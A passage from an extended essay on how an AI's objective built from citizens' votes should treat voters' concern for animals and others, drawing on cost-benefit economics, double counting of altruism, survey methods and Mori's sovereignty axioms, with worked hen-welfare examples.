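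If a vote is a judgement about what the AI should do, removing the voter's concern for non-voters can reverse it. Suppose a ban on cages lowers a voter's own welfare by 3 units, and she thinks the benefit to the hens is worth 5. She votes for the ban. An AI that ignores her concern for the hens counts only her loss and records her as opposing a ban she supports.

Adding a direct term to such votes creates a different problem, because it can violate the Pareto principle. Suppose a new barn would give the herd 4 units of welfare and reduce each of ten voters' welfare by 3. Each voter cares half as much about the herd as about herself, so she values its gain at 2 and votes against the barn. The votes add up to −10. A direct term that gives the herd's welfare a weight of 3 adds 12, which brings the total to 2, so the AI builds the barn even though every voter opposed it.

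The voters had already considered the hens when they made their decision, and the direct term overrides that decision. The designer may have good reasons to override the voters, for example if they are callous, but she should recognise that she is doing so. If the voters think that animals should have a direct term, as most of the Swedes in Johansson-Stenman's survey apparently did, including one carries out their judgement. Adding the voters' concern for animals as well would give the animals more weight than the voters asked for.

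A designer may also treat votes as evidence of how much hens matter. If ten voters each think the flock matters half as much as a person, their answers support a direct term of about 0.5, not 5, because their agreement doesn't make the flock matter ten times as much. A hundred more voters with the same opinion might make the designer more confident in 0.5, but they wouldn't give her a reason to raise it. If research on animal welfare suggests a weight of 1 and she trusts the two sources equally, she might choose 0.75.

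How much the voters' opinions should influence the designer depends on how reliable those opinions are. According to Waldron's *A Majority in the Lifeboat*, Dworkin didn't think that having more supporters guarantees that an option is right. Voters may care more about elephants than shrimp because elephants are more like people, without knowing anything about what either animal feels. Chang warns that a utilitarian who counts people's moral views becomes partly a pollster, who asks what others believe instead of finding out what is true. That is a strong objection to letting a poll settle the hens' weight, but a weaker one to using the poll alongside other evidence and correcting for known biases.

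Once she has used the voters' concern to set the direct term, she should not also leave it in their votes. If she did, the herd in the illustration would get 0.5 from the direct term and another 5 from the altruism channel, for a total weight of 5.5, which is eleven times what any of the voters thought it should have.

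## What cost-benefit analysis does with concern for others

Economists who evaluate public projects have argued about a similar double-counting problem since at least the 1980s. People will often pay for their neighbours' safety as well as their own, so an analyst who adds up everything they would pay may count the neighbours' benefit twice. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) describes a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, residents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. An analyst who left out concern for others would therefore omit about four fifths of the larger amount.

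### Willingness to pay and the compensation test

A person's willingness to pay for a change is the most she would pay to get it. If that amount is $30 for a new footbridge, paying $30 for it would leave her as well off as going without it. For someone the bridge would harm, the figure is negative. A conventional analysis, as *Citizen preferences and BCA* describes it, adds up what people would pay for their own private benefit. The analyst then compares the total with the cost.

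The usual justification comes from the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who both published it in 1939. A policy passes their compensation test if the winners could pay the losers enough to leave everyone better off. Suppose the bridge costs $50 and is worth $30 to one person and $40 to another. They could pay $20 and $30, and each would come out $10 ahead. If it costs $80, no division of the bill benefits both. Bergstrom proves that for people who care only about themselves, total willingness to pay exceeds the cost exactly when some division of the cost would leave everyone better off.

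A policy can pass the test even if the winners don't compensate the losers. Hicks recognized this problem and wrote that reforms without compensation had left economic progress with "a roll of victims". Bergstrom recommends treating the test as a first step and then working out who would gain and lose under a particular way of paying for the policy.

### Three kinds of concern

How the cost-benefit test treats altruism depends on what the altruist wants for the other person. *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021) defines nonpaternalistic altruism, also known as pure altruism, as caring about another person's well-being while respecting that person's preferences. A paternalistic altruist cares about one aspect of the other's life, such as health, regardless of what that person prefers. For example, if hens would rather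 stay inside with more feed, a nonpaternalistic voter wants them to have that, while a paternalistic voter may still want them to go outdoors.

A third motive, warm glow, is the satisfaction people get from the act of giving. The economist James Andreoni developed the idea in 1989. As Lusk and Norwood put it, a shopper with this motive buys cage-free eggs because it makes her feel good, not necessarily because it makes the chicken feel good. Bishop (2018) notes in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* that economists still disagree about how to define warm glow and whether to include it in economic values.

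Like the happiness Ng would count, warm glow is part of the giver's own life. But it comes from her own act, so she may get none if an AI bans cages without any contribution from her. A designer who estimates voters' concern from their donations could therefore count satisfaction that the ban doesn't produce.

### Why nonpaternalistic concern drops out

Bergstrom explains the main result with a story about Alice and Bob, who live together but keep separate budgets. They can rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. It has a study worth $100 to Alice and a lounge worth $100 to Bob. Neither would use the other's room, but each would pay $50 for the other to have it, because each likes the other to be happy. An analyst who adds up all four amounts gets $300, which is more than the extra rent, and advises them to move.

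If they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and loses $25. Their concern for each other makes this worse, because each is also sorry that the other has lost $25. The analyst counted the pleasure each would take in the other's room, but not the regret each would feel about the other's share of the rent.

A formula shows why the concern drops out. Let b be what each room is worth to the person who uses it, c each person's share of the rent, and a the weight each puts on the other's well-being. Then

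Alice's gain = (b − c) + a(b − c) = (1 + a)(b − c)

Since 1 + a is positive, Alice gains if b is larger than c and loses if b is smaller. Her concern for Bob makes the gain or loss bigger, but it can't turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. Here a is 0.5, so she loses 1.5 × $25, or $37.50. The move is worth making only if the extra rent is below $200, the sum of the two private values.

Johansson and Kriström give an argument that doesn't depend on the story's symmetry. Suppose Alice knows that Bob will pay exactly what the lounge is worth to him. He will then be neither better nor worse off, so she has no reason to be pleased or sorry on his behalf, and she will pay only what the study is worth to her. They show that the same reasoning holds for any number of people and for projects of any size.

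Bergstrom first made the general claim in 1982. The economist Michael Jones-Lee called it "rather arresting" and examined it more thoroughly in two papers, in 1991 and 1992. The claim implies that altruism can reduce what people are willing to pay. If Alice expects Bob to pay more for the lounge than it is worth to him, she will offer less for the apartment than if she were selfish. *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies* (Beeson 2020) cites two studies in which concern for others raised the value people put on a project and six in which it lowered it.

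The result is about projects that could leave everyone better off. An AI that adds up utilities also has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and there one-sided concern can change the outcome, as it did for Ng's altruist and egoist. So a designer can't assume voters' concern for one another will cancel out in the AI's objective, even if it does in the compensation test.

### Why concern for safety stays in

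Suppose instead that Alice and Bob are deciding whether to pay for a guard rail on a dangerous road. Each cares about the other's safety but not about the other's money. The extra safety is worth b to each of them, and each pays c. Alice's gain is now

(b − c) + ab = (1 + a)b − c

In the apartment example, she pays $125, gets safety worth $100 to herself, and values Bob's safety at another $50. She is $25 better off by her own standards, and so is Bob. The values they place on their own safety add up to only $200, so an analyst who counted only those would reject a $250 guard rail that both of them want. Their concern for each other stays in the analysis because neither minds what the other has to pay.

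Most people presumably care at least a little about other people's money too. Bergstrom reports Jones-Lee's finding that when concern for others focuses on their safety, the right value of safety lies between the private value and the full value including altruism. In a hypothetical case where each person puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's safety and 0.2 on the other's money, the gain is 1.5b − 1.2c, so the guard rail is worth building if each share of the cost is below 1.25b. The analyst should therefore count safety at 1.25 times its private value, which is more than a selfish person would but less than the 1.5 times that comes from adding all the concern for safety.

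When government agencies decide how much to spend on safety, they use a figure called the value of a statistical life, the most they will pay to prevent the death of one unidentified person. According to *The Value of Human Life*, agencies base this figure on what people would pay to reduce their own risks and ignore what people would pay to reduce the risks to others. Some economists defend this by arguing that counting altruism would make society spend too much on saving lives. *The Value of Human Life* replies that this defence overlooks altruists who care specifically about other people's safety.

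Counting paternalistic concern can go against what the beneficiary wants. If Bob would rather save money than be safer, Alice's $50 would help pay for something he would not have chosen. This is easier to defend in Bob's case, because he can vote against the guard rail, than in the case of a hen, which has no vote.

### Milgrom's objection and the replies

Economists also use willingness to pay to value things that people may never see, such as wilderness and endangered species. In these cases, private benefit is hard to separate from altruism. In *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, Paul Milgrom (1993) argued that analysts should add up only private valuations. According to Beeson, his reason was that counting altruistic values leads to inefficient outcomes. Alice and Bob's $250 apartment is an example, since both would be better off if they stayed where they were.

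Several environmental economists found this hard to accept. Michael Hanemann replied that a value people hold out of altruism is as legitimate as any other. Quiggin (1997), in *Altruism and Benefit-Cost Analysis*, notes that critics have called the assumption of selfishness inaccurate and likely to encourage antisocial attitudes in those who hold it. These are good reasons to take altruism seriously, but they don't justify the $300 figure. If Alice's sympathy for Bob is legitimate, then so is her regret at what he pays, and counting both returns the figure to $200.

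A better reply is that Milgrom's rule suits only one kind of altruism. Johansson (1992), in *Altruism in cost-benefit analysis*, addressed the charge of double counting and derived separate rules for different kinds. According to Bergstrom, Johansson also proposed asking people what they would pay for a project if everyone else paid a tax equal to what the project was worth to them privately. The project would then leave other people no better or worse off by their own judgment, so a nonpaternalistic altruist would add nothing on their behalf, but a paternalistic altruist could still report what their safety is worth to her.

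Flores (2002), in *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics*, found that even when people's concern for others is nonpaternalistic, a test that counts only private values can reject a good project. He calls this mistake selfish test error. Here is an invented example. Bob has only $20, which he needs for food, and a clinic that costs $40 would raise his welfare by 100 units. Alice is well off and would never use the clinic. A dollar is worth one unit of welfare to her, and she cares half as much about Bob's welfare as about her own. The private values can't add up to more than Bob's $20, so the clinic fails the test. But if Alice pays for all of it, she loses 40 units and gains 50 from Bob's recovery, so both are better off.

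The clinic does something for Bob that a small gift of money could not, so Alice need not already have been giving him money. Suppose an extra dollar is worth only 1.9 units of welfare to him. If Alice gave him $1, she would lose one unit and gain 0.95, so she keeps the dollar.

Bergstrom accepts that the private test can be too strict. If a project passes, some way of paying for it will leave nonpaternalistic altruists better off, but if it fails, such a way may still exist. He shows that private values are more reliable for deciding whether to have a little more or less of something. This result requires some technical assumptions. It also requires that people could not all gain just by moving money between them beforehand, a condition that is important for hens.

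### The cage ban in California

In *Animal Welfare Economics*, Lusk and Norwood applied the compensation test to Proposition 2, a ballot initiative to ban battery cages that more than 60% of California's voters supported in 2008. In their hypothetical case, mentioned earlier, the hens gain $100 million a year and people gain $25 million solely from concern for the hens, or $0.25 for each dollar the hens gain. The ban also costs people $75 million through higher egg prices, less satisfying substitutes and the closure of some farms. It passes the test easily if the analyst counts all the gains and losses to hens and people, but if only people are counted, there is a net loss of $50 million.

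The ban passes the compensation test if the hens could give up part of their gain to make people better off too. In principle, a regulator could arrange this by cutting back on something costly that hens value and people can use, such as feed. Lusk and Norwood consider a transfer of $99 million. People pay $75 million for the ban and lose another $24.75 million because they feel sorry for the hens, so even after the transfer they are $0.75 million worse off. They conclude that no transfer could benefit both sides.

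That conclusion is wrong. The calculation subtracts people's sadness at the transfer but omits the $25 million they gained from the ban in the first place, which the article had already credited to them. With that included, people come out $24.25 million ahead. If the hens give up T million dollars, then in millions,

people's net gain = −75 + 0.25(100 − T) + T = −50 + 0.75T

This is positive when T is more than about 66.7, and the hens still gain as long as T is less than 100, so any transfer between those amounts leaves both sides better off. The general formula in Lusk and Norwood's fuller paper, *Speciesism, altruism and the economics of animal welfare*, gives the same answer. Under that formula, compensation is impossible if people's private benefit and the hens' own benefit add up to less than the cost. Here they add up to $100 million, and the cost is $75 million.

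The problem Lusk and Norwood had in mind does appear if the ban costs more. Suppose it costs $110 million and everything else stays the same:

| Transfer from hens to people | Hens' net gain | People's net gain if the ban costs $75m | People's net gain if the ban costs $110m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100m | −$50m | −$85m |
| $80m | $20m | $10m | −$25m |
| $99m | $1m | $24.25m | −$10.75m |
| $100m | $0 | $25m | −$10m |

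The total benefit is still $125 million, so an analyst who adds everything will recommend the ban. But even if the hens handed over their whole gain, people would be $10 million worse off, so this time double counting changes the recommendation. The fuller paper contains a correct example of the same kind, in which a policy costs $150 and gives people $20 and animals $100 in private benefits, while people's concern for the animals adds $50. The sum of the benefits is $170, but no transfer can make up for the cost, because the private benefits total only $120.

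In the California example, both methods approve the ban if it costs less than $100 million and reject it if it costs more than $125 million. They disagree only in between. That $25 million range equals the altruistic gain, so double counting changes the result in more cases when concern for hens is stronger.

The reason is the same as for Alice and Bob. As long as people pay for the ban, their concern for the hens adds to its benefits, and nothing offsets this because the hens bear no cost for people to care about. Once the hens start paying, each dollar they give up reduces people's altruistic gain by $0.25, and the gain reaches zero when the hens have given up $100 million.

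Concern for others can also cause costs to be counted twice. Lusk and Norwood imagine a rule that gives hens nests but lets farmers double the size of the groups the hens live in, so the hens bear the cost. If the hens gain $100 million from the nests and lose $75 million from the larger groups, their net gain is $25 million and people's concern adds $6.25 million, for a total of $31.25 million. If people bore the $75 million cost instead, the total would be $50 million.

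This assumes that Californians care about the hens' welfare as the hens would judge it. If they care only about getting hens out of cages, they won't mind if the hens give up feed in return. At a cost of $110 million, people's net gain is then −110 + 25 + T, so any transfer between $85 million and $100 million leaves both sides better off. For these voters, the full $125 million is the right measure of benefit. A designer therefore needs to find out which kind of concern voters have before treating the overlap as an error. Experiments have given mixed evidence on which kind people have.

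Lusk and Norwood recommend three ways to avoid the conflict. An analyst can include animals' benefits directly and ignore people's altruism towards them, or include the altruism and leave out the animals' own benefits. In certain cases, the analyst can simply compare what the animals would pay with the total cost.

These methods all avoid double counting, but they can give different results. At the original cost of $75 million, the ban passes under the first method, because the hens' $100 million exceeds the cost, but fails under the second, because people's $25 million doesn't. Choosing between them requires deciding whether the hens' welfare counts in its own right, which can't be determined from the arithmetic of double counting.

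### When voters' concern adds up to more than one

Lusk and Norwood write that altruism, however large, can't make a policy acceptable to people if private and animal benefits together are less than the cost. But their algebra works only if people as a group gain less than a dollar from each dollar the hens gain, because it divides by one minus that amount. In California, the amount was $0.25. If it is more than a dollar, taking a dollar from the hens leaves people worse off.

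A large electorate could easily pass that limit. In the earlier illustration, just ten voters with a concern of 0.5 each reached 5. Bids in Lusk and Norwood's own auction, scaled up to all American adults, came to $12.7 billion for moving 1,000 hens out of cages. Even if the move were worth $1,000 to each hen, the hens would gain only $1 million in total, and people would gain about $12,700 for every dollar the hens gained.

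Suppose Californians as a group gained $5 for each dollar the hens gained. A ban that cost Californians $110 million and was worth $100 million to the hens would then bring Californians $500 million, leaving them $390 million better off without any transfer. The ban would still fail the private test, because the hens' $100 million gain is less than the cost.

The rejection makes some sense if people have a better way to help. They could spend the same $110 million on feed, which would be worth $10 million more to the hens than the ban. This is why Bergstrom requires that, before the project, no transfer of money could make everyone better off. Otherwise, he points out, even a small and completely wasteful project could count as an improvement if it came with a good enough transfer.

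But voters may never make that transfer. Each of the ten voters gains only $0.50 from giving the hens a dollar, so she keeps her money, even though all ten would gain if they all gave. If the AI can ban cages but can't organise the gift, ignoring voters' concern is a mistake, because it leads the AI to reject a ban that would leave both the hens and the voters better off.

Lusk and Norwood warn that when values are as uneven as the bids in their auction, a policy with a large total benefit could harm a large majority of the population. For everyone to gain, the few who care most would have to compensate the rest.

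The compensation test also measures a hen's interest by the resources she could give up. For this test, Lusk and Norwood drop their conversion factor and count a dollar to a hen as equal to a dollar to a person. Like Bob with his $20, a hen can't offer more than she has, however much she would suffer in a cage. An AI that compares welfare directly may therefore have good reason to approve a ban that fails the test.

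The hens are also unlikely to be compensated in practice. If a cheaper cage harms hens but saves farmers enough money to make up for the harm with better feed, the cage passes the test even if the farmers keep the money. Hens can't ask for what they are owed, so a designer who relies on the test to justify harming them should make sure that someone provides the feed.

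## Separating concern for others from self-interest in what voters report

A designer who wants to discount voters' concern for hens has to know how large it is, and a vote doesn't show that. Suppose a voter supports a cage ban that will cost her $20 a year. She may be willing to pay up to $25 a year because she thinks eggs from uncaged hens taste better, or she may notice no difference in taste and be willing to pay the same amount for the hens' sake. Her vote and her maximum price are the same in both cases, but an AI that removes her concern for hens should leave her vote unchanged in the first case and reverse it in the second.

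The price a person accepts also depends on what others will pay, as the model in *Citizen preferences and BCA* shows. Take Alice and Bob's larger apartment again, with a room worth $100 to each of them and a weight of 0.5 on the other's welfare. If the extra rent is C and Alice's share of it is t, she supports the move as long as

(100 − tC) + 0.5(100 − (1 − t)C) ≥ 0

Her answer then changes with her share of the bill:

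| Alice's share of the cost | Highest total cost she accepts | Her own payment at that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $250 | $50 |
| 50% | $200 | $100 |
| 80% | $167 | $133 |

An egoist in Alice's position would pay $100 in every row. If Alice and Bob split the bill equally, she offers the same amount as an egoist, even if she is altruistic. If Bob pays most of it, she offers less than an egoist would, because she minds what he has to pay. An analyst can therefore learn almost nothing about her concern for him from one price, but can work it out from two prices at different shares, at least if she answers consistently.

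### One's own safety and everyone's

The simplest way to separate the two motives is to ask about a private and a public version of the same benefit and subtract the private value from the public one. The fivefold gap in the Greensboro survey would then suggest a great deal of concern for others. But in six of the eight studies that Beeson cites, people would pay less for the public version, so subtraction would give a negative figure for altruism.

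Those people weren't necessarily spiteful. Like Alice when Bob pays most of the bill, they may have expected the policy to cost others more than it was worth to those others. Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues found in 2016 that people would pay more for their own and others' safety if each person paid what it was worth to them than if everyone paid the same tax. So the gap between a private and a public value reflects both concern for others' safety and concern for their money, and a designer can't use it to measure either one.

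For animals, the private version of the benefit would be better eggs with no improvement in the hens' lives. Lusk and Norwood's auction instead removed the private benefit, because people bid to get hens out of cages whose eggs they would never eat. The bids therefore measure concern for the hens much more cleanly than the shop price of cage-free eggs does. They could still include warm glow, because the bidder would be the one who got the hens out.

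A tester could estimate the warm glow with a second group. She would tell its members that a sponsor will cut his own gift by a dollar for every dollar they give, so that the hens get the same whatever they do. If the first group gives $20 on average and the second gives $6, only about $14 of the first group's gift is for the hens' sake. (These figures are invented.)

### What people assume others will pay

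Johansson proposes telling each person that everyone else will pay exactly what the project is worth to them. The safety surveys left what others would pay unspecified. Johansson and Kriström show how much difference this can make with a numerical example, in which an altruist with a disposable income of 20,000 considers a 1% improvement in an environmental good that is worth 198 to her. If she knows that the other person in the example will pay his own valuation, she reports 198.

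Surveys more often name a price and ask for a yes or no, and the respondent assumes that everyone faces the same price. The improvement is worth 394 to the other person, so she thinks he is getting a bargain and says yes to any price up to 263.6, a third more than her true figure. If money matters more to him, the improvement is worth only about 132 to him, and she refuses any price above 158.6, about 20% below her true figure, because she worries about what he has to pay.

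A designer could avoid this by telling people what others will pay and then asking them to name their own amount. But people can try to influence the result by naming a very large or very small amount, which a well-designed yes-or-no question discourages. Johansson and Kriström, who call this a catch-22, suggest asking one group a yes-or-no question about the private benefit alone and another group about the total, with follow-up questions about motives. The analyst would then use the first group's figure for anyone who turns out to be a pure altruist. This relies on people knowing their own motives and reporting them honestly, which is hard to expect if generous motives sound better.

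Concern for other shoppers can distort a voter's answer about hens in the same way. Suppose she would pay $20 for the hens' sake but knows that a cage ban will raise egg prices for poor families, which bothers her as much as losing $8. She will then agree to pay only $12, and an AI that treats the $12 as a measure of her concern for hens will underestimate that concern by 40%. Telling her that the government will compensate those families would bring her answer back to $20.

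Johansson's device can also be applied to hens. The tester tells voters that the hens will leave their cages but lose feed worth exactly as much to them, so they end up no better or worse off. A nonpaternalistic voter will then pay nothing for their sake. If a voter still offers money, she cares about the cages themselves, whatever the hens would prefer.

### Cash or nicotine patches

Gifts can reveal the same difference without a hypothetical question. In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) let people donate to a diabetes patient who smoked. The patient was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the shop price. He would therefore rather have had the price of the patches in cash, and a donor who respected his preferences should have preferred to give money.

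Some participants could give only money and others only patches. Average donations were 40% higher in the patches group. When participants could give both, more than 90% of donations were patches. The result held in three more experiments, which changed the wording, replaced the money with food stamps, or used exercise.

That is strong evidence of paternalism about health, at least toward a patient whose smoking is an obvious danger to him. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism*, found something similar when they let people restrict other people's options. Participants seemed to steer others toward their own ideals, and didn't remove the options they wished they could resist themselves. Their choices in the laboratory predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

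If people care about hens in the same way, they will pay for the life they think a hen should have. A designer could test this by asking voters to choose between two equally expensive gifts to the hens, one that hens choose when they can, such as extra feed, and one that appeals to people, such as a view of a meadow. She would learn little about the hens' welfare from votes for the meadow. Those votes would also overlap less with a direct term for the hens' welfare, because much of the concern behind them is for something other than what is good for the hens.

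### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

*Citizen preferences and BCA* proposes asking people to choose from behind a veil of ignorance, an idea that Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls made famous. Each person knows how a project's costs and benefits fall on every position in society, but imagines having an equal chance of occupying any of them. She then names the highest total cost that society should accept for the project.

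With two people, the method makes nonpaternalistic concern disappear. Let x₁ and x₂ be what the project is worth in each position, and let a be the person's concern for whoever is in the other one. Her expected gain is the average over the two positions:

½(1 + a)(x₁ + x₂ − C)

She accepts any cost up to x₁ + x₂, however much she cares about others and however the tax is divided. Paternalistic concern still affects her answer. With the mixed weights from the guard-rail example, she accepts a cost of up to 1.25 times the sum, as before.

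The paper illustrates the difference with a simulated society of three people who each put a weight of 0.2 on the others' welfare. Each project they consider costs £600 and brings £600 of benefits. One project mainly benefits the poorest person, while the richest pays half the tax. If the three know their positions, the amounts they would pay for it add up to only £558, so an analyst would reject it. For another project, which mainly benefits the richest, the total is £602. Behind the veil, both projects are worth £600.

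According to *Preferences Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, a seminar report from Harvard's CHDS, the economist Susan Chilton and her co-authors also tried the method in a laboratory experiment and a field survey, and found that it was feasible and reduced bias. In the experiment, the researchers put 204 participants in pairs and gave one member of each pair 100 tokens and the other 150, with each token worth £0.05. Over 22 rounds, participants stated the most their pair should spend on something that would pay each member a known return, sometimes knowing which position they held and sometimes not. The researchers varied how the pair would split the cost, then played one round for real money.

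When participants knew their positions, they behaved much like Alice. If the poorer member's share of the cost was 10 percentage points above her share of the benefit, she was willing to pay about 1.2 tokens more and the richer member about 3 tokens less, so the pair's total fell by about 1.7 tokens. Behind the veil, the same change raised the amount by about 1.1 tokens, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The researchers conclude that the veil removed the distortion. The result is consistent with that, but a rise of 1.1 is not much closer to zero than a fall of 1.7, so a larger experiment could still find an effect.

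A choice behind the veil is also a poor measure of kindness, since the chooser might turn out to need help. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) used a laboratory experiment to study why people favour redistribution. As participants became more certain of their incomes, their preferences became more extreme. Bjerk concludes that most people want redistribution as insurance against their own bad luck and not for the sake of equity. An AI that treated all support for redistribution behind the veil as altruism would greatly overestimate how altruistic people are.

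Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, designed an experiment to separate these motives. They varied whether the person choosing the tax knew her own pre-tax income and whether the redistribution affected her. Someone who sets a tax for a group she doesn't belong to has nothing to gain or insure against, so her choice should reflect only her concern for the group.

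If the veil covers only people, the voter knows that she won't be a hen, so her answer still includes her concern for hens. If it covers hens too, she has to imagine living in a cage, and her answer becomes a guess about how bad that is for a hen. That guess may help set the direct term, but an AI that adds it to a direct term is again counting the hens twice.

### When no question can separate them

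All these methods need cases in which one person's outcome changes while everyone else's stays the same, or the reverse. Mori shows that such cases sometimes don't exist. Suppose three people are to receive three houses, one each. The first person values the result at 2 if she gets house A, 1 if she gets B and 0 if she gets C, whichever of the others gets which of the remaining houses. At least two explanations fit:

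| Her house | Overall value | If she cares only about her own house | If she also cares about the others' houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 + 0 | 2 − 2 |

In the first explanation, she is an egoist who likes A best. In the second, she would most like to live in C herself, but she wants the others to have B and C so much that she prefers to take A. She can't get a different house unless somebody else does too, so every choice she makes, even between gambles, fits both explanations equally well, and more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

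Adding a fourth house solves the problem, because she can then move into the empty one while the others stay where they are. Any change in how she values the result must come from her own house. Letting the designer leave one of the three houses empty also works. Mori finds the same problem with school places, where one spare seat solves it, and with choosing partners, because nobody can change partners alone.

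An AI can't separate a voter's concern for hens from her self-interest if she only ever compares two packages: cheap eggs from caged hens and expensive eggs from uncaged ones. Suppose the AI knows that she values the second package at 5 more than the first. The higher price may be worth −3 to her and the hens' relief 8, or the figures may be −10 and 15. The AI needs a case that changes only one of the two, such as a tax that raises the price of eggs by the same amount while the hens stay in cages. If she rates that at −3, the hens' relief is worth 8 to her. Governments can tax eggs or subsidise barns, so such cases are possible and the designer only has to ask voters about them.

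Climate policy is harder because neighbours share a climate, which is one of the physical limits that restrict the possible outcomes in this area, as Mori mentions. A voter can't have cooler summers unless the people next door have them too, so her support for cooler summers doesn't show how much of it is for them. The AI could ask what air conditioning is worth to her, or what she would give to protect a distant country from floods, but neither is quite the same benefit. It could also ask her to imagine a cooler climate only over her own house, but Mori notes that people may find it difficult to form preferences about impossible outcomes.

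The calculation for eggs also assumes that her two kinds of preference simply add together. If she can't enjoy an egg when she thinks about the cage it came from, the hens' housing changes what her own breakfast is worth to her, and subtraction can't cleanly separate her self-interest from her concern for the hens.

### What an AI could ask, and the cost of a wrong estimate

An AI could ask a voter how much she would give up to get hens out of their cages on farms she will never buy from, and tell her that nobody else will pay more for eggs. Taste, price and sympathy for other shoppers would then not affect her answer. The AI could ask again on the condition that, as in Ng's thought experiment, she will forget her decision and never hear about the hens. Whatever she still offers comes from concern alone, not from warm glow or the pleasure of knowing that the hens are better off. In a third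 version, the hens leave their cages but lose feed that they value equally. Her offer then shows how much of her concern is about the cages rather than the hens' welfare as they would judge it.

It would be best to give each version to a different group of voters, as Johansson and Kriström do with theirs, so that people don't adjust one answer to fit another. The AI then learns only averages, which are enough if it simply adds up the votes, because the herd's total weight depends on the voters' combined concern and not on who feels it. An AI that normalises votes needs an estimate for each person.

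Suppose the AI subtracts its estimate of each voter's concern for the herd from that voter's vote. In the illustration with ten voters, each voter's true concern is 0.5, and the direct term already gives the herd the weight of 1 that the designer wants. If the AI estimates the concern at 0.4, it leaves 0.1 in each vote, and the herd's total weight is 2. If it estimates 0.6, it subtracts 0.1 too much from each vote, and the total falls to 0. At 0.7 the total is −1, so the AI ranks the herd suffering above the herd thriving, even if no voter gains from the suffering.

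With more voters, smaller percentage errors do the same damage. If a million voters each have a concern of 0.001, subtracting an estimate that is 10% too low leaves the herd with a weight of 101, and subtracting one that is 10% too high leaves it with −99. The AI would have to know the average concern to within 0.1% to keep the error smaller than the direct term of 1. The yes-or-no prices in Johansson and Kriström's example were wrong by a fifth and by a third. A designer who subtracts an estimate should therefore at least keep the herd's weight from falling below its direct term.

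## Removing altruism from the votes

A designer can correct the overlap by keeping the direct term and counting only what each voter wants for her own life. The objective is then

objective = Σsᵢ + dh

In the illustration with ten voters, this lowers the herd's total weight from 6 to the 1 the designer intended, and the weight stays at 1 however many voters join. Dworkin, and Harsanyi in his later work, wanted to exclude concern for others because they thought counting it was unfair. Mori arrives at nearly the same objective from the idea that a person should have the final say over what affects only her.

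### Deferring to the person affected

In Mori's model, an outcome for society is a list with one entry for each person, such as the job or treatment she gets. Each person ranks gambles over these lists by expected utility, and so does society.

Mori's main axiom is individual sovereignty. If two gambles differ only in what happens to one person, society must rank them as that person does. Suppose Alice would rather cycle without a helmet, and her choice changes nothing in anyone else's life. An AI that respects sovereignty must prefer that she cycle without one, however much her neighbours worry. Mori calls a society that breaks this rule paternalistic, even if it agrees with the person about which outcomes are good. For example, a car passenger and society may both want him to avoid serious injury, but society may be more cautious about the risk and make him wear a seat belt.

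Mori also assumes that people's preferences about their own lives are separate from their preferences about other people's. For example, two lotteries might each give Alice and Bob a 50% chance of a holiday. In the first, either both go or neither does. In the second, exactly one goes. Mori assumes that Alice is indifferent between the lotteries, because her chances are the same in both and so are Bob's. She may care a lot about whether Bob gets a holiday, but not about whether he gets it when she does. By a result Fishburn proved in 1965, her utility is then the sum of a self-regarding part and an other-regarding part, as in the formula sᵢ + aᵢh.

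Mori proves from these assumptions that society's utility must be a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, with positive weights. The proof starts with pairs of gambles like the two lotteries. Alice is indifferent between them, and everyone else's prospects are the same in both, so sovereignty requires society to be indifferent too. Society's utility therefore also splits into a part that depends on Alice's outcome and a part that depends on everyone else's.

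The same holds for Bob and everyone else. We can turn any outcome into any other by changing one person's entry at a time, and each change adds an amount that depends only on that person's entry. Society's utility is therefore a sum with one term per person. To find Alice's term, Mori holds everyone else's outcome fixed. Society must then rank all gambles over her outcomes as she does. Two expected-utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their scale and starting point, so Alice's term is her self-regarding utility multiplied by some positive number.

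An axiom about choices that affect one person can also settle choices that affect everyone. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cycling without a helmet at 1 and value the other's wearing one at 3. A law that made both of them wear helmets would leave each better off by 2. But the change can be made in two steps. Putting a helmet on Alice changes only her outcome, and she would rather not wear it, so the AI must count that step as a loss. Putting one on Bob is a loss for the same reason. Since both steps are losses, the AI must oppose the law even though Alice and Bob both want it.

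This breaks the Pareto principle. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even a much weaker form of liberty, in which each person decides between just one pair of outcomes, conflicts with that principle if people's preferences are unrestricted. Mori gives up the Pareto principle to resolve the conflict, and notes that many economists find the principle less compelling when people have preferences about one another's lives.

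### Using altruism to set the weights

Altruism still has one possible role, which is to supply the weights society needs to compare a gain for Alice with a gain for Bob. Mori points out that people already make such comparisons, for example when they choose which charity to give money to.

For his second theorem, he assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else, and agrees with each person about what is good for that person. He admits this is a strong assumption. He then places three conditions on how society combines preferences. First, if everyone has the same preferences, society must share them. Second, it must not matter who holds which preferences. Third, if a choice affects only some people, society must consider only preferences about those people. For example, when society compares school places for two pupils, the answer must not change because a third pupil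 now likes a different school.

If there are at least three people, only one rule satisfies all three conditions. Society's ratio between two people's weights must be the geometric mean of everyone's ratios, which is the nth root of the product of the n ratios. Suppose Alice values a certain gain for herself at 4 times a certain gain for Bob, Bob values Alice's gain at a quarter of his own, and Cleo values Alice's gain at 8 times Bob's. The product of these ratios is 8 and its cube root is 2, so society gives Alice's gain twice the weight of Bob's.

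An ordinary average of the ratios would give contradictory results. If Cleo were neutral, the ratios 4, ¼ and 1 would average 1.75, so Alice's gain would count for more than Bob's. But the inverse ratios, ¼, 4 and 1, also average 1.75, so Bob's gain would count for more than Alice's. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

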